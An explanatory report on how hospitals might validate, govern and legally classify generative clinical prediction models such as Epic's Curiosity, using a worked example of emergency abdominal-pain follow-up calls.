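# Bringing generative clinical prediction models into hospital care

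## Generative prediction models and their arrival in hospitals

A generative clinical prediction model is a computer model trained on a very large number of health records to produce the next event in a record, such as a diagnosis, a drug order, a blood result or another visit. It can generate a possible future for a particular patient by adding one event after another. The futures differ from one run to the next, and the share of them that contains a given event, such as a hospital admission, serves as an estimate of the patient's risk of that event.

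Hospitals already use risk scores such as the National Early Warning Score, which adds up points for a fixed set of measurements to identify inpatients whose condition may be worsening. Such a score serves one purpose, whereas a generative model isn't built for any particular purpose, and staff can use the same set of simulated futures to answer almost any question about a patient's next months. Epic, an American supplier of hospital record software, developed the largest model of this kind, Curiosity, and is preparing to build it into that software. Hospitals will then have to decide which of its forecasts, if any, their staff should act on.

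A hypothetical emergency department discharges 1,000 adults with abdominal pain each quarter, and 40 of them return within 30 days and need admission. The department wants a nurse to phone the patients most likely to do so, and plans to call everyone whose forecast risk at discharge is 10% or more. Whether this is a good plan depends first on what the forecast risk means and how it is produced.

### From a record to a sequence of tokens

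Generative clinical models split a health record into small pieces called tokens, as language models do with text. Each token is one coded unit of the record, such as a diagnosis, a drug order, a laboratory result band or a stretch of time. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (Waxler, Blazek and colleagues, 2025) describes Curiosity's vocabulary of 7,105 tokens.

Suppose a patient in the department is a 52-year-old woman. Her sequence starts with tokens for her sex, race, age at her first recorded visit and the period in which her record begins, the last two in five-year bands. Her visits follow in chronological order. The emergency visit begins with a start token, followed by the department's specialty and then her complaint, with one token for the pain and one for the abdomen. Each diagnosis code is split into up to three tokens, from general to specific, so K86.1, a code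 for chronic pancreatitis, becomes K86 followed by a token for the final digit. A drug order takes up to three tokens, which do not include the dose.

A blood test produces two tokens. One identifies the test, and the other shows which tenth of all results for that test the patient's result falls in. If her lipase, an enzyme that rises when the pancreas is inflamed, is in the top tenth, the sequence doesn't show whether it is just inside that band or alarmingly high. Thirteen other tokens represent gaps in time, from "1–5 minutes" up to six months, and longer gaps repeat the six-month token.

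Curiosity's input sequence leaves out much of what her doctor knows. It contains no clinical notes, images or free-text reports, and the model's first version also omits allergies and vital signs such as her temperature. The sequence can include a billing code showing that she had a scan, but not the radiologist's description of it.

The average patient in Curiosity's data has about 1,280 tokens, and the model can take in 8,192 at once. If a patient's history exceeds that limit, the software drops the oldest part, including the demographic tokens at the start.

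### How the model learns, and how it forecasts

During training the model works through real sequences and, at each position, assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary being the next one. The training program then compares those probabilities with the token that actually came next. The penalty is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model had given to the true token: about 0.7 if *p* was 50%, and 4.6 if it was 1%. Over a whole record the quantity to reduce is the average

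−(1/T) Σ log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

where yₜ is the token at position t and T is the length of the sequence. Small adjustments to the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, bring this average down. Nobody has to mark which patients returned to hospital, because the record itself supplies the right answer at every step.

To make a forecast, the software gives the model the woman's sequence up to discharge. It draws the next token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the sequence and repeats. Each time token moves the simulated clock forward. The resulting timeline is one possible continuation of her record. In one timeline, she sees her family doctor after nine days and has an ultrasound. In another, she returns to the emergency department on day four and is admitted to a ward.

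If the software draws 100 timelines and 7 contain an admission within 30 days, her forecast risk is 7%. That is below the department's 10% threshold, so she gets no call. Another 100 draws might give 5 or 9 timelines with an admission. Renc, Grzeszczyk and colleagues (2025) use this method in *Foundation Model of Electronic Medical Records for Adaptive Risk Estimation*, simulating 100 timelines per patient and dividing the number containing the event by the total. Curiosity's formula also accounts for timelines that end too early. Each timeline has a maximum number of tokens, and a patient with a busy record may reach it before day 30. Waxler and colleagues leave out such a timeline unless the event has already occurred in it. If 5 of the woman's 100 timelines stopped short without an admission, her risk would be 7 out of 95, or 7.4%.

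To build a conventional model, analysts collect past discharges, label each one according to whether the patient came back and needed admission within 30 days, and fit a formula or a set of decision trees to those labels. For the 52-year-old woman, the model returns a single figure, perhaps also 7%. If the department then wants her chance of returning without needing a bed, or of a cancer diagnosis in the next 18 months, the analysts must create new labels and train again. With the generative model, they only have to count a different outcome in the 100 timelines. Forecasting an outcome for which the model received no specific training is called zero-shot prediction. The conventional model has the advantage that all of its training went into the one outcome the department cares about, while the generative model had to learn to reproduce everything in the record, most of which has no bearing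 on the woman's abdomen.

### What the performance figures measure

Discrimination is how well a model ranks patients who have the event above those who do not. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Here, AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient from the 40 who came back had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen patient from the 960 who did not. Random forecasts would give an AUROC of about 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The department has 40 × 960 = 38,400 such pairs, so an AUROC of 0.77 would mean that the model puts about 29,600 of them in the right order.

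A model is well calibrated if its predicted risks match observed rates, so about 30% of patients given a 30% risk should have the event. A model can rank patients well and still be poorly calibrated. If it doubled every patient's true risk, the order of the patients and the AUROC would not change, but a patient with a true risk of 5% would be given 10%. A department that phones patients at 10% or above would then call that patient.

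That matters because the department acts at a threshold, the forecast risk at or above which the hospital does something. Suppose 40 of the 1,000 patients later return and need admission, and 20 of them are among the 100 patients who reach the 10% threshold. Sensitivity, the share of patients with the event whom the model flagged, is then 20 out of 40, or 50%. Positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who have the event, is 20 out of 100, or 20%. The nurses call 80 people who would not have needed admission and don't call 20 who do need it. A lower threshold would catch more of those 20 but require more calls. AUROC is not enough to choose the threshold, because the choice depends on how long a call takes and what it can prevent.

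Positive predictive value also drops as the event gets rarer, even if the model ranks patients just as well. If only 10 of the 1,000 had returned, the same sensitivity and false alarm rate would produce roughly 88 flags, of which 5, or about 6%, would be correct.

### Curiosity

Curiosity was trained on Epic Cosmos, a pool of de-identified records contributed by hospitals that use Epic's software. In August 2025, Cosmos covered more than 300 million patients from 310 health systems, mostly in the United States. Epic first called the model family CoMET or Comet, as in its *Comet a new medical intelligence for clinical and operational insights*.

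Waxler and colleagues, most of whom work at Epic, with others at Microsoft Research and Yale, filtered this pool before training. They kept only adults with at least two face-to-face visits inside a two-year period between January 2012 and April 2025. That left 118 million patients and 115 billion medical events, represented as 151 billion tokens. They used data from a random 90% of the patients for training and drew the test cases from the other 10%.

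As Waxler and colleagues describe the filter, patients had to be at least 18 on January 1, 2012, which excludes everyone born after January 1, 1994. Curiosity's training records for 22-year-olds would then date from 2016 or earlier. This matters to hospitals because emergency departments see many 22-year-olds with abdominal pain.

The three Curiosity models have 62 million, 119 million and one billion parameters. Their architecture is based on Qwen2, a language model, but they were trained from random weights, so they contain nothing learned from text. The largest was trained on 1.7 trillion tokens, about twelve passes over the training data.

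Before settling on these sizes, the team trained many smaller models to find the best use of a given amount of computing. The ideal number of parameters grew in proportion to computing raised to the power 0.520, and the ideal amount of data to computing raised to the power 0.512, so four times the computing calls for about twice as many parameters and twice as much data. Accuracy on most clinical tasks was still improving at the largest size. This gives Epic a strong reason to build a bigger successor, so the model a hospital validates will probably be replaced.

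The evaluation covered 78 tasks. For comparison, Waxler and colleagues trained conventional models separately for each task, on up to 5 million labelled patient histories. These strong baselines were regressions, boosted decision trees and, for some tasks, a transformer of the same design as the middle Curiosity model. The largest Curiosity model matched or beat the best of them on most tasks, but the results varied considerably between outcomes, as this selection of their AUROC figures shows.

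| Outcome | Patients | Curiosity | Best single-purpose model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission within 30 days | Leaving hospital | 0.770 | 0.717 |
| Acute worsening of heart failure within 2 years | With chronic heart failure | 0.827 | 0.788 |
| Kidney disease moving from stage 3 to stage 4 or beyond within 1 year | With type 2 diabetes, on a new drug | 0.796 | 0.774 |
| Heart attack within 1 year | Treated for high blood pressure | 0.828 | 0.828 |
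| Heart attack within 1 year | Treated for hyperlipidaemia | 0.809 | 0.855 |
| Stroke within 1 year | Treated for hyperlipidaemia | 0.815 | 0.855 |
| First dementia diagnosis within 2 years | Aged 60 or over | 0.921 | 0.933 |

The readmission result rests on 10,000 discharges, about 11% of which led to a new admission within 30 days. Only the largest Curiosity model clearly outperformed the conventional model. The middle one scored 0.723, hardly better than the conventional model, and the smallest scored 0.706, which is worse. A hospital that reads that Curiosity beat the standard approach on readmission therefore needs to know which size of model was used.

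For patients with hyperlipidaemia (raised blood fats such as cholesterol), Curiosity performed worse on all eight outcomes. Waxler and colleagues say the reasons remain unclear. The rarity of some outcomes may play a part, because the gaps were wide for heart attack and stroke, which under 4% of these patients had within a year, and small for chronic heart failure, which 20% had. But heart attacks were nearly as rare among patients with high blood pressure, and there the models performed about equally well, so the hypertension results would have been a poor guide to the hyperlipidaemia ones.

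For predicting new disease in the general population, Curiosity had the best AUROC on one of six tasks and the best PR-AUC on all six. PR-AUC roughly averages positive predictive value over the range of thresholds. For a first diagnosis of congestive heart failure within two years, Curiosity's AUROC was 0.891 but its PR-AUC was only 0.184, compared with 0.125 for the conventional model. Just 1.3% of those patients developed the disease, and when an event is that rare, even a model that ranks patients very well will mostly flag people who never develop it.

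Two other results are relevant to the invented department. Waxler and colleagues tested how well Curiosity could distinguish patients about to receive a diagnosis from people with related diseases of the liver, pancreas and bile ducts. At the start of the visit when the diagnosis was made, AUROC was 0.818 for pancreatic cancer and 0.594 for acute pancreatitis. The second figure is not much better than chance, and an emergency doctor would very much like to foresee pancreatitis in someone with abdominal pain. Curiosity also forecast laboratory values poorly. Its average error for total cholesterol was 43 mg/dL, compared with 31 mg/dL for conventional models, partly because its tokens record results only as ranges.

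The team tested calibration on the number of visits a patient would make in the coming year, and it looked good. For example, the predicted chance of having no hospital admission was off by 1.7 percentage points on average. For 30-day readmission, the team reported only discrimination, but a department that calls every patient with a predicted risk above 10% would also need to know how well calibrated those predictions are. The test patients came from the same health systems and years as the training patients, and the team did not examine calibration within demographic groups.

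### Relatives, and the state of the evidence

Much of Curiosity's method, including the tenths for laboratory results and the time tokens, comes from ETHOS, the model that Renc and colleagues use. ETHOS was trained on about 285,000 patient timelines from a single Boston hospital. It did better than early warning scores and several machine-learning models at forecasting admission from the emergency department and return within 72 hours of discharge. The second task is similar to the invented department's question. Renc and colleagues add that ETHOS may perform worse at other hospitals unless it is retrained, and that frontline clinicians have not yet formally tested its usability.

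Foresight, which Kraljevic and colleagues published in 2024, also uses doctors' notes, which Curiosity leaves out. Its developers converted the notes into standard medical concepts and trained the model on those together with the coded data. Delphi-2M forecasts much further ahead, simulating people's future health for up to 20 years. According to *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, it was trained on data from 400,000 participants in UK Biobank, a British research cohort, and forecasts rates of more than 1,000 diseases. Its developers then tested it on data from 1.9 million people in Denmark without changing its parameters.

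Much of the field has weaker evidence behind it. Wornow and colleagues reviewed more than 80 models built on health records. According to Waxler and colleagues, the review found that many were trained on narrow data, such as one hospital's records, and that the tests often used stand-in tasks, where a good score may not mean any real effect on care.

Models lose accuracy when they move between hospitals, though generative models may lose less than older methods. Burkhart, Solo and colleagues (2026), in *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records*, trained models on intensive care records from three American health systems and tested each model at the other two. Across twelve outcomes, the average AUROC of their best generative model fell from 0.810 at the system where it was trained to 0.785 at the others, while that of a conventional decision-tree model fell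 from 0.793 to 0.715. To make predictions with the generative model, they fitted a simple regression for each outcome to the model's internal numerical summary of a patient's first 24 hours, rather than simulating timelines. The result is encouraging about what generative models learn from records, but it leaves open whether risks estimated by counting outcomes in simulated timelines stay accurate at a new hospital.

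Epic is moving faster than this literature. It opened Curiosity to researchers at Cosmos organisations in February 2026, according to its *A Discussion About Curiosity—and the Future of Healthcare AI* (2026). At its annual users' meeting that August, Epic said that twenty healthcare organisations were working to validate the model and that it would release Curiosity as an integrated part of its record software in March 2027, as reported in Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026). Any organisation that contributes to Cosmos will be able to use it. Researchers at Yale have already tried Curiosity on emergency patients with abdominal pain.

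Curiosity could be used very widely. Epic holds 43.7% of the American market for acute-care record software and says more than 3,700 hospitals have installed its products. Judy Faulkner, its chief executive, told the meeting that Curiosity can offer possible answers "even when there's no published study to review". This makes the model attractive, but it also means a hospital has no outside evidence to check those answers against.

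### One model, many uses

Waxler and colleagues end their list of future work with governance and human-factors research, the study of how people use tools at work. They argue that a model with so many clinical uses requires a deep understanding of how to introduce each one into clinical work and then extend it. They also call for strong evaluation frameworks. Most of the team works for the model's developer, so it is to their credit that they acknowledge a hospital needs more than 78 accuracy results to know how to use the model.

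Approval processes built for single-purpose tools will not fill the gap without changes. When a committee reviews a conventional readmission score, the outcome and patient group are already defined and a study has validated the score for that outcome, so approving the tool also approves its use. Curiosity can predict many outcomes, and a good result for readmission is not evidence that it predicts the others well. A conventional model did better at predicting stroke in patients with hyperlipidaemia, and Curiosity's forecast for acute pancreatitis was close to chance.

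Departments can also add new forecasts without prompting the usual review. Previously, a department that wanted another forecast had to find analysts, data and money, and the request would eventually reach someone responsible for questioning it. Once the timelines exist, the department only has to count a different outcome in them. In an afternoon, it could turn the abdominal pain follow-up list into a list of likely frequent attenders, with a different outcome and a different action attached, and there would be no new software to review. Replacing the model changes every forecast in the hospital on the same day, including those the committee approved based on the old version. Epic has promised case-by-case evaluation before Curiosity enters daily use but hasn't specified who will carry it out.

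## Defining each use and deciding who approves it

A hospital needs a fixed record of what each forecast is for, because a department can change what it counts in the timelines within an afternoon. This record, called the intended-use statement, briefly names the patients, the outcome, when the forecast is made, who receives it and what action that person may take. It also lists the uses the hospital has ruled out. A statement is precise enough if two analysts working independently could apply it to the hospital's records and find the same patients and outcomes. "Patients at risk of coming back" is too vague, because one analyst might include people who left before a doctor examined them and the other might not.

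### A statement for the abdominal pain calls

For the invented emergency department, a full statement could look like this.

| Part | Statement |
|---|---|
| Patients | Adults aged 18 or over with a recorded complaint of abdominal pain whom the department sends home after a clinician has examined them. Analysts report results separately for patients under 33 and for patients with no earlier visit on record. |
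| Outcome | A new emergency visit within 30 days that ends in admission to a ward. Returns on the first day count. Planned admissions do not. |
| Moment | When the clinician signs the discharge, using only what the record contains at that minute. |
| User | The department's follow-up nurse. Other staff do not see the forecast. |
| Action | If the forecast is 10% or more, the nurse reads the record and phones the patient within two days. The nurse may give advice, bring an appointment forward or ask the patient to come back. |
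| Excluded uses | Deciding whether to admit, discharge or scan a patient; suggesting a diagnosis; cancelling a call that a clinician has requested; forecasts for children; lists of frequent attenders. |

The outcome differs from the one in Curiosity's published readmission test. Waxler and colleagues tested patients leaving a hospital stay and excluded anyone readmitted within a day, because such records often reflect transfers or clerical errors. The emergency department can't exclude these patients, because it needs to identify people like someone who goes home with early appendicitis and returns the next morning. If the analysts count every admission in the timelines, a gallbladder operation booked for next week will raise a patient's forecast, so they should count only an emergency visit followed by an admission. Curiosity's vocabulary also has no token for a particular hospital. A simulated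 return could be to any hospital, while the department's 40 patients all returned to that department, and the forecasts may run high for that reason alone.

The wording specifies the moment of the forecast because a model tested on old records could otherwise use information that would not yet be available in the department, and so do better in the test than it could in practice. Epic Cosmos records only the day of a diagnosis, and Waxler and colleagues place diagnoses at the start of the visit. They place a laboratory result at the time staff took the sample, which is earlier than the time the laboratory reported it. A forecast "at discharge" could therefore use a lipase result that came back an hour after the patient left, or a diagnosis that a coder added that evening.

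Two groups of patients need separate results because of how Waxler and colleagues chose the training data. By Curiosity's planned release in March 2027, everyone under 33 will have been born too late to be in that data. The two-visit minimum also excluded anyone who came once and never returned, so the forecast risk of coming back is probably too high for a tourist with no earlier record.

How much error the department can tolerate depends on the action. About 100 flags a quarter means eight calls a week, and an unnecessary call takes a nurse a few minutes. If a doctor used the same forecast to decide who could go home, a mistake could kill a patient. Under the statement, the doctor therefore does not see the forecast, because a doctor might take 3% as reassurance about a patient with a tender abdomen.

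### Uses to reject at the start

A hospital can reject a proposal without testing the model if the model receives too little of the information a clinician would need to make the same forecast.

Suppose the medical wards ask for a forecast of which inpatients will deteriorate in the next 12 hours. The input to the published Curiosity models doesn't include vital signs, notes or any record of which drugs nurses have given. If a patient's blood pressure falls and breathing quickens over an afternoon, nothing in the input changes. Two patients with the same history, orders and blood results would get the same forecast even if one of them was in shock. The input would include an order for an antibiotic, but not whether the patient received it.

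Hospitals also have tools designed for this job, such as the Epic Deterioration Index, a machine-learning score for inpatients. In *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, Cheng (2026) describes Nahass and colleagues' evaluation of an AI system that automatically called a hospital's rapid response team. They found that the alerts were associated with fewer inpatient deaths, though this doesn't prove that the alerts saved lives. The published Curiosity results cover only accuracy on past records, so the wards have little reason to switch.

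A children's emergency department should get the same answer. Waxler and colleagues left children out because their care follows different patterns, with routine check-ups, growth measurements and doses that depend on age. A forecast for an eight-year-old with abdominal pain would be based entirely on adults' records.

The abdominal pain calls can still be a suitable use, even though the model receives neither the doctor's examination nor the scan report. Deterioration over hours shows up mainly in the measurements that are missing, whereas a return within 30 days also depends on long-term illness and past hospital use, which the codes record. The missing information is a reason to expect modest accuracy, but the nurse can make up for some of it by reading the record before phoning.

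The hospital should record why it rejects a proposed use, because the reason may no longer apply to later models. Waxler and colleagues suggest adding children's records, vital signs, images and notes to those models. If the hospital records that it rejected the ward proposal because the model lacked vital signs, it will know to reconsider the proposal when a later model includes them.

### One approval or many

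A hospital could approve Curiosity once and let departments use any forecast it produces, or it could approve every use separately.

The main argument for a single approval is the staff time that separate reviews would take. *A framework for the oversight and local deployment* (Bedoya, Economou-Zavlanos and colleagues, 2022) reports that Duke University's health system, which has one of the better-documented review programmes, was managing 52 models. Curiosity's published evaluation covered 78 tasks, 50% more. If a full review took 40 hours of staff time, 78 reviews would take 3,120 hours, or about a year and a half of one person's work, and a new version of the model would require them all again. Useful forecasts would go unused while they waited for review. Much of the work would also be repeated, since the data feed, security arrangements and supplier are the same for every forecast.

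The argument for approving each use separately is that accuracy varies between outcomes, as Curiosity's results for readmission and raised blood fats show. The consequences of an error also vary, as shown by a risk tool from the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an American alliance of health systems, companies, academics and patient groups. CHAI's *AI Governance in Community Health* (2026) describes how reviewers rate a tool as low, medium or high risk on a series of questions.

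One risk rating depends on how close the tool is to the patient. The abdominal pain calls rate high because a health professional uses the forecast as part of a clinical judgement. The rating would be low if managers used the same timelines to estimate how many beds they will need next month. Another rating depends on whether a suitable expert always reviews the output before anyone acts. The calls rate low here because the nurse reads the record first, although nobody reviews the 900 patients whom the model didn't flag. Both uses would probably rate medium on access to the training data, because Epic has described the data in some detail but a hospital can't inspect all of it. If a hospital gave a single approval for all uses, it would have to ignore these differences or treat every use as if it were the most dangerous one.

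It is better to do the shared work once and keep a short file for each use. The shared technical review covers whatever is the same for all forecasts: whether the hospital's codes are converted into the right tokens, how many timelines the software generates, how often they end early, and who can see the output. Waxler and colleagues describe a check that hospitals can use at this stage. They generated 25 simulated years for each of 20,000 patients and compared how often each diagnosis, drug, test and procedure appeared in those years and in the patients' real ones. They also counted impossible codes, which were rare. A hospital that repeats this check on its own patients could discover, for example, that one laboratory's potassium results never reach the model, so that each department doesn't have to discover the problem separately.

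The file for each use can then be about two pages long. It holds the intended-use statement, the model's accuracy for that outcome at that threshold, a comparison with what staff do now, the expected workload, a named owner and an expiry date. A use rated high risk needs a longer file and a full committee discussion. If a department changes the outcome, the patients, the user or the action, it needs a new file. If Epic replaces the model, the hospital repeats the shared review and the analysts rerun the accuracy test in every file, which is quick if they have kept the code.

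A two-page file is easy to sign without reading, and a department in a hurry may not write one at all. The hospital can deal with missing files by setting the software to display only forecasts that have an approved file. Signing without reading is harder to prevent, and it is the main reason to limit how many files a committee considers at one meeting.

Epic has promised case-by-case evaluation, and its own examples show why each use should be judged separately. They range from long hospital stays to the emergence of pancreatic cancer, where a false alarm means frightening news and invasive tests. But even a thorough evaluation by Epic would cover only part of the file. Epic can measure how well Curiosity forecasts an outcome across many hospitals, but it can't know whether this department has a nurse free to make eight calls a week, or what happens to a patient who doesn't pick up.

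A hospital should therefore ask Epic for its results on each use and enter them in the file as outside evidence. *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, September 2025 guidance from Joint Commission and CHAI, contains three questions to ask any supplier before buying: how it tested the tool for the intended use, whether it will tune or validate the tool on a sample that resembles the hospital's own patients, and how it looked for bias.

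### Five approval gates

Each use should then pass through five gates, and at each one a named person can stop it. The figures below are ones the invented department might choose. It must set them before anyone sees a result, because afterwards it will be strongly tempted to change them.

| Gate | Evidence required | Who signs | What stops progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | Intended-use statement, list of model inputs, risk rating, view on legal classification | Head of the emergency department and committee chair | An essential input is missing, an existing tool already does the job, or nobody is free to act on the forecast |
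| Retrospective test | Forecasts for three years of past discharges, set against what happened | Senior analyst from outside the department | The flags miss more than 60% of the patients who returned, or exceed 130 a quarter |
| Silent running | Three months of live forecasts that clinicians do not see | Senior analyst and head of IT | Forecasts arrive late, or live flags differ from those in the retrospective test for reasons nobody can explain |
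| Pilot | One quarter of real calls, with a log of who answered and what the nurse did | Chief nurse and head of the emergency department | Nurses can't keep up, patients come to harm through a flag or a missed one, or the calls rarely change anything |
| General use | Results from all earlier gates, named owner, monitoring plan, expiry date | Full committee, which informs the hospital's board | The owner has no time or budget for the work, or an incident remains unresolved |

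Hospitals should reject more proposals at intake than at any later stage, because review takes the least effort there. A department that can't say who will phone the patients can't use even an accurate forecast.

A hospital needs both the retrospective test, which measures the model's accuracy, and silent running, which checks whether the forecasts arrive before the nurse's shift ends and rest on the same data as in the test. Three years of records contain about 480 returns. If the model flagged half of them, the margin of error on its sensitivity would be about 4 or 5 percentage points either way. A single quarter of silent running has 40 returns, and the margin would be about 15 points, which is too wide to settle whether the model is accurate enough.

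Someone with no stake in the project should judge the accuracy test and sign off on the result. The head of the emergency department, who wants the tool, can propose the calls and help run the pilot. The chief nurse signs off on the pilot because nurses will do the work. The pilot can show that the calls are feasible, but with only 40 expected returns, it is too small to show whether they prevent admissions. The committee shouldn't let anyone present a quarter with few admissions as proof of benefit.

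A use that fails goes back to the gate where the problem is. For example, if the retrospective test produces 200 flags, the department might raise the threshold to 15%. It would then have to amend the statement and repeat the test, because a higher threshold will also miss more of the patients who return.

### What Duke and the national guidance provide

Duke's programme comes closest to this sequence. Its committee for Algorithm-Based Clinical Decision Support, known as ABCDS Oversight, keeps an inventory of AI tools and evaluates them at checkpoints from development or purchase through to monitoring, according to Duke Health's *Empowering Safe, Fair, and Effective AI in Healthcare*. Duke Health lists the stages as design, selection or development, then testing, demonstration and deployment. *Translating ethical and quality principles for the effective, safe and fair development* describes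 how Duke also created a written guide with standard criteria to make local oversight objective.

A readmission score takes one line in the inventory. Curiosity could take one line or 78, depending on whether the inventory lists models or tasks. With only one line, the committee would lose track of what staff were using it for. The inventory could instead give the model one line and link it to an entry for each approved use, which would match the shared review and the short files.

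Duke's committee shows the range of people such decisions require. Duke AI Health's *The ABCDS Oversight Committee* lists the chief health information officer and the vice dean for data science as co-chairs. The other members include the chief nursing information officer, a surgeon who helps run clinical operations and a nursing professor who works on AI and health equity. A hospital lawyer co-chairs a subcommittee on regulation.

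Few hospitals have a vice dean for data science. Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and CHAI instead describe the group's members by expertise: executive leadership, regulation and ethics, IT, safety reporting, clinical work, and cybersecurity and privacy, along with people who represent affected staff and patients. One person with suitable technical knowledge should lead. They add that the group need not be a new team, and that the hospital's board should hear regularly about AI use and its results. For the abdominal pain calls, the most useful extra member would be a nurse who will make them and will know how many patients answer an unknown number.

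The 2025 guidance is deliberately high-level and sets out seven areas of responsibility, from privacy to staff training, but no sequence of checkpoints. CHAI's lifecycle partly supplies this sequence in six stages: define the problem, design the system, engineer it, assess it, pilot it, then deploy and monitor it. The assessment stage includes local validation and a silent evaluation on live patients. CHAI calls for local validation "when applicable", which makes sense for a scheduling chatbot, but a hospital shouldn't use that wording to skip local validation of Curiosity.

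In May 2026, CHAI released governance playbooks in eight areas, with examples and tools for putting the guidance into practice (CHAI, 2026). More than 150 people helped develop them. In June, Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification for organisations that can show they have suitable governance, safeguards, monitoring and training (MedWrench, *Joint Commission Releases Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare Certification*, 2026). The law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman (2026) points out that the programme does not assess individual products or appropriate use cases. A certified hospital may well have a good committee, but certification is not evidence that Curiosity's readmission forecast works there.

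### Capacity, and what small hospitals can do

It is hard to say how many hospitals could carry out such a process today. CHAI reports that 72% of health systems use or pilot AI tools and that under 30% have a formal governance framework, but it gives no source for either figure, so they are at best a rough indication. They also don't measure how many hospitals check a predictive model for accuracy or bias on their own patients, which matters more because a hospital can have a framework without having tested anything.

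Small hospitals have the hardest task. CHAI lists their difficulties as limited IT, stretched compliance teams, high staff turnover and little power to negotiate with suppliers. They also have too few patients to collect outcomes quickly. A rural hospital that discharged 100 adults with abdominal pain a quarter, of whom 4 returned and needed admission, would need 30 years to collect the 480 returns that the larger department has in three.

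CHAI recommends that small organisations explore shared services with their peers. For example, ten similar hospitals could pool their retrospective tests and pay for one analyst between them. The pooled result could still hide a hospital where the model does badly, so each should run its own silent period to check that the data arrive properly and the number of flags is manageable. The Joint Commission and CHAI also suggest using existing quality and safety committees, and accept that the supplier may provide some of the monitoring.

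The paperwork is the easier part because CHAI's templates are free. They include an intake questionnaire and a model card, which Healthcare Dive describes as a standard form that records a model's intended use and possible risks. A small hospital can ask Epic to complete a card for each forecast the hospital is considering, and can decline the forecast if Epic won't complete one.

It should also approve fewer uses. A hospital with one part-time analyst might manage two or three, and it should choose ones where a wrong forecast leads to nothing worse than an unnecessary phone call. It can leave the pancreatic cancer forecasts to hospitals with the staff to test them.

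## Finding which laws and regulations apply

At the intake gate, the hospital needs a view on legal classification, which for the abdominal pain calls depends mainly on whether the forecast counts as a medical device. In the United States, the supplier of a device must meet federal requirements that often include a review before sale, whereas other decision support software can go straight into a hospital's record system. Epic must classify its own product, but the hospital should get Epic's reasoning in writing and compare it with the intended-use statement, because Epic may have classified a different use.

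Several of the rules changed in 2026, and one will change again on December 28. The hospital should date its classification and note which version of each rule it used.

### The American exemption for decision support

Congress exempted some decision support software from device law in December 2016, through the 21st Century Cures Act. To qualify, software must meet all four criteria in section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its interpretation of these criteria in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on January 6 and reissued with a minor correction on January 29. This guidance isn't binding, but it shows which products the FDA intends to regulate.

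| Criterion | The abdominal pain forecast | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| The software does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns from monitoring equipment | Curiosity receives codes, orders and finished laboratory results | Meets it, with some doubt about repeated tests |
| It displays, analyses or prints medical information | Diagnoses, drug orders and test results all qualify | Probably meets it |
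| It supports a health professional's decision without giving a specific output or directive | The nurse receives a single risk figure | Fails it, but FDA may choose not to enforce the device rules |
| The professional can independently review the basis of the recommendation | The nurse has time and the full record, but the figure comes without reasons | Uncertain |

FDA's own examples leave it unclear when repeated tests count as a pattern. Software that uses a series of troponin results over 24 hours to estimate the size of a heart attack is a device, because it analyses a pattern. Software that interprets an inpatient's daily blood chemistry and suggests several options for fluids is not a device. A forecast for a woman who had three lipase tests in one emergency visit falls somewhere between these examples, although the three results are only a small part of the full record it draws on.

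Later versions of Curiosity may be harder to keep exempt from regulation if they include vital signs and images. According to FDA, vital signs from separate visits generally don't form a pattern, but hourly heart rate and oxygen readings do. Software that analyses such a pattern, or any scan, doesn't qualify for the exemption. Adding these data could therefore make the same phone calls a regulated use.

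The inputs also need an accepted connection with patient care. FDA gives the example of software that predicts cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the supplier adds genetic variants with no established relevance, the software becomes a device. Curiosity's tokens are mostly ordinary clinical facts, so it probably meets this requirement, but nobody has shown that most of them matter for abdominal pain.

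### Risk scores after January 2026

Under FDA's 2022 guidance, software that produced a risk score did not qualify for the exemption. McDermott's *FDA loosens the reins* notes that the new version drops this language and lists a risk score among the products for which FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements. This policy applies if a single score is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. An FDA official confirmed the change at a town hall in March, recorded in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026).

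FDA hasn't defined "clinically appropriate", but one figure seems appropriate for the calls, since the nurse only needs to know how likely a patient is to return and need admission. The policy is weaker protection than the exemption because the software still fails a statutory criterion, and FDA could start enforcing the rules again without a new law. McDermott goes further than FDA by describing such software as exempt from the device definition.

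Developers had pressed for a change like this. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), critics of the 2022 version, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, argued that it imposed conditions with no basis in the statute and held back innovation.

Who uses the forecast also matters. The follow-up nurse counts as a health professional because nurses are licensed. If the department gave the list to an unlicensed call handler, or showed patients their own risk in an app, the forecast would no longer be advice to a health professional, so the policy on single scores would not apply.

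### Time pressure and the basis of a forecast

Because that policy covers only software that meets the other criteria, how the calls are classified depends largely on whether the nurse can review the basis of a forecast. FDA looks first at whether the user has time to do so, because it is concerned about automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output when other evidence should overrule it. This tendency increases when people have to act fast.

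A forecast of a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours fails for this reason, while a forecast of death within 90 days of a lung transplant can qualify for the policy. Qualification depends on how quickly the professional must decide. At the town hall, the FDA official said that some forecasts of harm within 24 hours could qualify, and that use in acute care does not by itself make software a device. The department's nurse has two days and reads the record first. If the department later required a call within an hour because appendicitis is urgent, its legal position would weaken.

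One example in the guidance is uncomfortably similar to the calls. FDA counts software that predicts hospital admission for heart failure from measurements such as daily heart rate, oxygen level and blood pressure as a device, because it considers the output specific and the decision time-critical. The department also predicts admission, but it can argue that its forecast, made once at discharge, doesn't call for a same-day response the way daily readings do. The distinction is reasonable, but FDA doesn't explain which feature of the heart failure software was decisive.

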